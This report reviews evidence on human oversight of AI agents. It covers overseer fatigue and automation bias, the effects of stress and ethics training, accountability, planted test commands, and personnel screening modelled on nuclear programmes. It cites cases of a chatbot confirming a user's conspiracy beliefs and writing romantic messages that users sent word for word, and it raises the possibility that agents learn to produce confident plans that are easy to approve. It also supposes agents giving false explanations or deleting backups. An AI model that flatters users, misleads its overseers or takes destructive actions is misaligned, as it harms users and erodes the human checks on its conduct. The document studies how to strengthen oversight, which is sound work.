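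Sharma and colleagues had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations that consumers held with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that risked giving the user false beliefs, replacing the user's moral judgements with the AI's, or leading the user to act against their own values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief in an elaborate conspiracy, or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

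Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

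The low rate for software is only slightly reassuring for people who oversee coding agents. The researchers' scale measures control over decisions that involve a person's values and rates help with purely technical tasks as no risk to the user's actions. A developer who lets an agent choose every command could therefore receive the lowest score, even if they no longer understand what the agent is doing. Most of the figures also describe potential harm. The researchers found signs of actual harm less often, but could not see what most users did after a conversation ended.

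Users gave conversations with moderate or severe risks a thumbs-up more often than average. They may have wanted someone to agree with them or make a decision for them, and some may have regretted it later. An overseer's satisfaction with an AI system is therefore weak evidence that the system supports good judgement.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine many of these findings to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They claim that people must watch agents during a task, because checking the final output misses some errors and cannot undo some harms. This requires attention, knowledge of the task and critical thinking. But an agent produces more material than a person can review, and, as Bainbridge argued, the person's abilities fade without practice.

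Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings and judge agents partly by whether users approve of the results. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it is short and sounds confident. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of quality, later systems may produce more such plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. The high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found for risky conversations make this plausible. But those ratings came from consumers, and Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility, not as something researchers have observed in full.

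Besides the studies of colonoscopy, flattery and consumer conversations, the argument draws on a 2025 experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues that measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, and a 2026 study of developers by Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu. The developers tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests.

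| Evidence | Who took part | What it shows about a lasting decline in oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Doctors who used an AI tool | Possible loss of a skill that oversight needs |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | People who wrote essays | Little, because they were not overseeing an agent |
| Shaw and Nave | People who solved puzzles with an assistant | Reliance on wrong answers at the time, not a decline |
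| Cheng and colleagues | People with personal conflicts | Influence on confidence, not on the ability to find errors |
| Sharma and colleagues | Consumers who used a chatbot | Influence mostly on personal decisions |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Developers who oversaw coding agents | Shortcuts they take now, but not whether they once did better |

Only the last study in the table is about people who oversee agents, and it does not measure change over time. Passi co-wrote that study, the position paper and the report on the biology laboratory, so the three are not fully independent. Mitchell and colleagues also cite blog and forum posts by developers who find the work tedious. The posts are useful descriptions, but their writers have a reason to complain. The colonoscopy study is the best evidence of lasting harm, but it concerns the use of an AI tool rather than oversight as such. None of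 this evidence appears to include repeated tests of the same overseers over months to see whether they catch fewer dangerous actions.

*Looks Fine to Me* provides a weak test of the argument that using agents wears down people's ability to oversee them. If it does, frequent users should find fewer hidden defects, but experience with agents was unrelated to how many defects participants fixed. Participants also fixed more defects as the session went on, from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. With only 36 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate decline, and improvement over an afternoon does not rule out a loss of skill over a year. But the results do suggest that overseers can improve when someone shows them what they missed.

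Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents' abilities are growing faster than researchers can study the effects on people. Both points are fair, and they are a good reason to test overseers regularly. But they show only that adapting is harder, not that people fail to adapt or that the work itself makes overseers worse.

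### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed millions of interactions and found that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when needed.

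The pattern counts against the simplest version of the claim that oversight degrades the overseer, because users who stopped paying attention as they gained experience would probably interrupt less. One would also expect this pattern from people who have learned where an agent tends to go wrong.

Other explanations are possible. Users who dislike the tool may give up long before 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more skilled or more interested from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where the agent needs correcting more often. Users who have switched off approval requests can no longer refuse an action in advance, so interrupting becomes their main way to object. The additional interruptions could replace only some of their earlier refusals.

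A developer may stop an agent because it is about to expose customers' data, or because they have changed their mind about the colour of a button. Anthropic's figures would therefore be stronger evidence of good oversight if experienced users interrupted dangerous actions in particular, and did so in time. Watching an agent and stepping in can work well when it goes wrong over many steps, but will rarely stop a single command that deletes a company's only backups within a second.

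## Evidence on training, working conditions and screening

An employer who wants better oversight can train overseers, change how they work, or select them more carefully. Researchers have tested versions of all three, mostly with students, soldiers, doctors and pilots. There appears to be no published trial in which researchers trained people to oversee AI agents and then counted the dangerous actions they stopped.

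### Training people for stress

In 1990, two years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Much of its work concerned stress-exposure training. *Stress Exposure Training*, by Driskell and Johnston, divides this training into three phases. Trainees first learn what to expect in the stressful situation and which errors people tend to make in it. They then practise particular skills, such as switching between tasks, and finally use those skills while instructors gradually add noise, time pressure and other strains. Driskell and Johnston warn that skills learned in a quiet classroom may not carry over to stressful conditions, and that the training works only if trainees experience some success. Starting a new on-call engineer with a simulated catastrophe could therefore do more harm than good.

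The method comes from stress inoculation training, which therapists developed to treat phobias, anger and pain. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants. The last column of the table converts its correlations into a comparison with untrained people, assuming groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Correlation with training (r) | Share of untrained people that the average trained person outdoes |
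|---|---|---|
| Less anxiety about the specific task | 0.51 | 88% |
| Less anxiety in general at the time | 0.37 | 79% |
| Better performance | 0.30 | 73% |

The performance result matters most for safety, but it comes from only 11 comparisons, one of them outside a laboratory. Training reduced anxiety more than it improved performance, so an engineer who feels calmer after a course may not be much better at reading a log. Additional sessions also reduced anxiety but did not improve performance.

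People who acted out their new skills improved their performance far more (r = 0.48) than people who only imagined using them (r = 0.16). Smaller groups also did better. The formula Saunders and colleagues fitted to the data implies that the performance benefit disappears in a group of about 15. If the same is true of AI oversight, a company should have a few engineers at a time rehearse a night-time alert instead of giving the whole department a lecture.

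A later meta-analysis, *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, covered practice under pressure in sport and law enforcement. With one extreme result excluded, it found a medium effect on performance (g = 0.67), for both beginners and experienced people. But it called for tests of whether the benefit lasts and whether it appears in real situations.

In one Navy trial, Entin and Serfaty (1999) taught teams of naval officers to change how they coordinated when the workload rose. These teams did better in simulated air defence than teams without the training. In another, Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) found that stress training still helped when trainees faced a new source of stress or a new task. This is encouraging for AI companies, because their engineers cannot rehearse every kind of failure. Still, nobody can know whether the training would have saved Flight 655, since it would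 not have put the aircraft's altitude on the captain's main screens.

### Practice with automation that fails

Trainees can also practise with a system that sometimes goes wrong. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, later excluding one. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during training, when it missed two of ten faults.

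In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and saw missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone had little effect, but the first group seems to have learned almost as much from a single real failure as the second group had learned from the training. The groups were very small (80% was probably eight people out of ten), so the exact percentages mean little.

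Students who had learned to watch for the aid's missed alarms were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis from it. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when it raised no alarm. An engineer who has practised with a monitor that misses break-ins may therefore still believe an agent's false explanation of a command. Training would have to include examples of each kind of failure.

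Training would also have to cover how to interpret evidence, because about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to disprove it.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are consistent with this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". For example, students Skitka taught about automation errors followed fewer wrong instructions than the other students, but still followed many.

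In a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with access to advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These physicians scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped, but the training did not stop the planted errors from lowering scores.

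### Accountability for accuracy

Telling pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. But in a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions if they expected to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making them accountable for another part of the task, such as speed, did not have this benefit.

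*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result for 52 students who had to identify targets in a simulated battle. Those with an aid that was right 60% of the time made more errors than those with an aid that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared when participants were held accountable.

Professional pilots may already feel accountable without being told, which would explain why the instruction had no effect on them. An AI company's engineers could respond like either the pilots or the students. What the company measures probably matters more than whether it uses the word "accountable". If managers ask engineers to explain only late releases, the engineers have a reason to approve commands quickly.

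### Battlefield ethics training

Most of this training aims to improve attention and judgement. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) evaluated a programme that aimed to change conduct. In US Army surveys in Iraq in 2006 and 2007, 13% to 14% of soldiers admitted to damaging civilians' property unnecessarily, and well under half said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. The commanding general of one division then ordered ethics training for everyone under his command.

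The session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Soldiers watched short clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what the characters should have done. Each leader taught the leaders immediately below, who then taught their own subordinates. They used a script but related it to their unit's situation. The researchers compared anonymous surveys of randomly selected soldiers from one brigade, taken a few months before and a few months after the training.

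| Answer | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged property when it was not necessary | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian when it was not necessary | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a member of the unit mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a member of the unit for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |

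The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that. The outcomes are also more relevant than those most ethics courses measure, because the soldiers reported what they had done and seen rather than what they knew or thought.

The trial had no randomised control group because the whole division received the training, so something else may have changed between the surveys. Violence in Iraq fell sharply in this period, and Warner and colleagues found that intense combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. They argue that the soldiers surveyed after the training had seen at least as much combat as those surveyed before it. But the surveys counted combat since the start of the deployment, and the later group had been in Iraq about three times as long. About half of each group had been attacked or ambushed, which suggests that the later months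 may have been quieter.

A better argument for the training is that, in the Army's wider survey, soldiers who had spent longer in Iraq behaved worse and were less willing to report others, so the brigade's conduct might have been expected to deteriorate without it. The soldiers may also have become more careful about what they admitted after hearing their commanders condemn misconduct, although the surveys were anonymous. The training probably did some good, but how much is uncertain.

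Warner and colleagues credit the leaders' involvement more than the films. An AI company could do the same by having executives discuss with staff when to stop a test, using real incidents such as the decision of 27 June at OpenAI. But the Army study did not compare leaders with other teachers, so it is not evidence that executives would do this better than an outside trainer.

### Changing the work

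The EDPS and Mitchell et al. recommend many changes to overseers' working conditions. Evidence from other kinds of work gives most of these changes some support, but few researchers have tested them on people who oversee AI.

| Change | Best evidence | Tested on people checking AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer and weightier decisions | Comparison of two hospitals | Only in a simulation |
| Own judgement before AI advice | Randomised experiment with online volunteers | Yes, but for advice, not agents |
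| Rotation and breaks | Experiment with airport screeners | No |
| Known test cases | Laboratory experiment on visual search | No |
| Protected authority to stop | Randomised trial with medical students | No |
| Reviewers who gain nothing from approval | Randomised trial with pollution auditors | No |

**Fewer decisions.** Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations so often that they ignore most of the warnings. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared a hospital that ranked its warnings by severity with one that presented them all alike. Doctors changed the prescription after 29% of warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second. Doctors at the second hospital overrode about two-thirds of the most severe warnings, while those at the first complied with all of them because the software did not let them override any. Other differences between the hospitals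 may also have affected the results. An AI company could likewise block any command that would delete its only backups, instead of relying on a developer to notice it.

**Judging before seeing the advice.** Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, such as having them decide first or wait for the advice. People followed wrong suggestions less often than when the system only gave an explanation with its suggestion, but they liked these designs least. Developers who can choose their own tools at work may therefore avoid the safer ones.

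**Rotation and rest.** EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes of other work or rest. Daniela Buser and colleagues (2020) had professional screeners examine images for an hour, with or without breaks. Detection rates stayed stable either way, but screeners without breaks reported more distress. Breaks may still be worthwhile for the screeners' sake. An hour-long simulation is also little evidence of how screeners perform at the end of a long shift.

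Shorter shifts may not reduce errors if they increase each person's workload. In a 2004 hospital trial, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more than on one without them. In a larger trial in six children's intensive care units, which Landrigan's team published in 2020, serious errors were more common on the shorter shifts. Doctors on those shifts also had more patients each, and the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for this. An AI company that shortens its on-call shifts without hiring anyone may similarly overload its engineers, even if they are less tired.

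Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software called Threat Image Projection to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The software immediately shows screeners whether they caught the fake threat. A 2007 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues offers some support for the idea. Volunteers caught more targets during periods when targets were rare if they also had short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback.

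If a developer reviews 1,000 commands a week, 5 of them dangerous, adding 20 harmless imitations each week raises the share that the developer should stop from 0.5% to about 2.5%. The company can also use the imitations to estimate how reliably the developer catches dangerous commands, but a precise estimate takes months. If the developer catches 80% of the imitations, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points after one week and 5 after three months. The imitations have to look like real dangers, or developers will learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such monitoring to judge staff performance, which would give developers a reason to focus on passing the tests rather than reading carefully.

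**Authority to stop.** The EDPS describes a Polish employment service whose staff were formally allowed to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. What a superior says can greatly affect whether people speak up. In a 2014 trial by Marie Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, a senior surgeon either encouraged or discouraged medical students from speaking up during a simulated operation, and later gave them a clearly wrong instruction. Of the students the surgeon had encouraged, 82% challenged the instruction, compared with 30% of those the surgeon had discouraged. The students had known the surgeon only briefly, so the trial does not show how long the effect of such encouragement would last.

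Teaching people to speak up is harder. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some of 71 practising anaesthetists to a workshop on this before a simulated operation. Those who attended were not significantly more likely to challenge their colleagues. These trials suggest that an AI company should put more effort into how executives respond to a request to pause a test than into training staff to speak up.

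**Independent reviewers.** The EDPS reports that staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme formally had to review automated debt notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody who benefits when an AI system's output is approved should oversee it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a similar principle at several hundred industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Still, it is unusually strong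 evidence that reviewers' honesty depends on who pays them.

### Screening people who handle nuclear weapons

The US armed forces screen everyone who guards, maintains or could launch a nuclear weapon through the Personnel Reliability Program. Before admitting people, officials interview them and check their security clearance, medical and mental health history, work record, and use of alcohol and drugs. A certifying official, usually the unit's commander, makes the decision with advice from medical staff. The checks continue after admission. Members must report their own problems and those they notice in colleagues, and the certifying official can take anyone off nuclear duties immediately, even if the only reason is a course of strong painkillers.

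The Department of Energy, which builds the weapons, runs a similar scheme with a yearly medical and psychological evaluation and random drug and alcohol tests. Supervisors who have reason to doubt someone's reliability must remove that person at once. Under the rules, temporary removal is a precaution and is not in itself a reason to cut the person's pay.

Between 1975 and 1990, 2.5% to 5% of people in the military programme lost their certification each year, according to Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University who studied it. In 1977 this meant almost 5,000 of about 119,000 people. Alcohol, drugs and poor performance were common reasons, so most of these people were probably not would-be saboteurs. The figures measure how often commanders removed people, but not how many accidents this prevented, because nobody knows what those people would have done if they had stayed.

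### Why most people who fail a screening test are safe

Suppose 1 overseer in 1,000 is unsafe, meaning likely to cause serious harm on purpose or through severe illness. Suppose also that a company gives 100,000 people a test that flags 90% of the unsafe ones (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the safe ones (its specificity).

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
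| Cleared | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 people flagged (1.8%) are unsafe. The test is fairly accurate, but there are so many safe people that even the small share it wrongly flags greatly outnumbers the unsafe ones. For half of the flagged people to be unsafe, the specificity would have to be about 99.9%, which no psychological test is likely to achieve.

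A second test with the same accuracy would raise the share to about 24% if its errors were independent of the first test's. But anyone who can fool one questionnaire can probably fool another. The two tests together would also miss 19 of the 100 unsafe people instead of 10.

A test's warnings are much more likely to be correct when the problem is common. If 10% of overseers are too tired to work safely, about two-thirds of the people flagged by a test with the same accuracy would actually be too tired. Errors also do less harm, because someone wrongly flagged loses a shift instead of a career. Employers therefore have a better case for checking whether someone is fit to work tonight than for trying to predict who will one day do something terrible.

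Warner and colleagues' later survey shows how poorly a diagnosis can predict conduct. Forty-two soldiers had symptoms of PTSD and 28 admitted to damaging property or hitting someone unnecessarily, but only eight were in both groups. Removing everyone with PTSD symptoms would have excluded 34 soldiers who reported no such misconduct and kept 20 who reported some. After the researchers accounted for combat and other factors, PTSD no longer predicted this kind of misconduct.

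### Cheating among certified officers

In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly exam on their duties. By the end of the month, it had implicated 92 officers, about half of the base's launch officers. All of them worked under the Personnel Reliability Program.

The officers needed 90% to pass, and most could probably have passed without cheating. According to Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, they cheated to get 100% because commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote. The Air Force later removed nine leaders at the base and made the exam pass/fail.

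A programme that looks for unusual individuals is poorly suited to finding a problem that half of the staff share. Members had a duty to report unreliable colleagues, but reporting this problem would have exposed their friends and perhaps themselves. The case also suggests a risk for companies that plant test commands. If managers base promotions on the results, developers may start to tell each other what the tests look like.

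### When screening discourages honesty

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. He had suffered from severe depression several years earlier, and the aviation authorities knew this when they allowed him to fly. In the months before the crash, he saw several doctors about new symptoms. One of them recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the flight. Neither he nor the doctors told his employer or the authorities.

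The French accident investigators, the BEA, concluded that pilots had strong reasons to hide such an illness. Pilots who reported it could lose the right to fly, and therefore their career and income. The co-pilot also had a loan to repay for his training, and his insurance would not have fully covered his lost earnings. The doctors risked prosecution under German confidentiality law, which did not clearly define when a danger to the public justified disclosure.

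A more lenient system might not have saved the passengers, because a man planning to kill might have kept silent anyway. But in a survey of 3,765 US pilots by William Hoffman and colleagues (2022), 56% said they had avoided or altered their health care for fear of losing their medical certificate. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share may be lower.

If half of the unsafe people hide their symptoms, a screening test that would otherwise flag 90% of them flags only 45%. Those who also avoid treatment may become more dangerous than they would have been without the test. The BEA recommended peer support groups and measures to reduce the financial cost of reporting an illness. The EU has since required airlines to give pilots access to peer support and to assess them psychologically before they start work.

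### Screening at AI companies

No AI laboratory appears to have published a programme that checks its overseers' mental fitness and reliability as the nuclear programmes do. Company disclosures mainly concern theft. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had tightened staff screening because of the threat of Chinese espionage. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2024) urged AI companies to set up insider-threat programmes to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that access to the weights of its most capable models would need authorisation from two people. This control is useful regardless of the two people's state of mind, unless they conspire.

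A full nuclear-style programme would be hard to justify for every developer who approves commands, because it would flag many safe people and might lead others to hide their problems. It makes more sense for the few people who could single-handedly disable a laboratory's monitoring or release a dangerous model. For on-call engineers, a company could start by letting them hand over a shift when they feel unfit, without giving a medical reason or losing pay. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would improve their decisions.

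Screening also tends to stop below the top of an organisation. In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The president can order a nuclear attack, but does not have to pass the Personnel Reliability Program. An AI company that screened its on-call engineers but not the executives who can overrule them would leave a similar gap.
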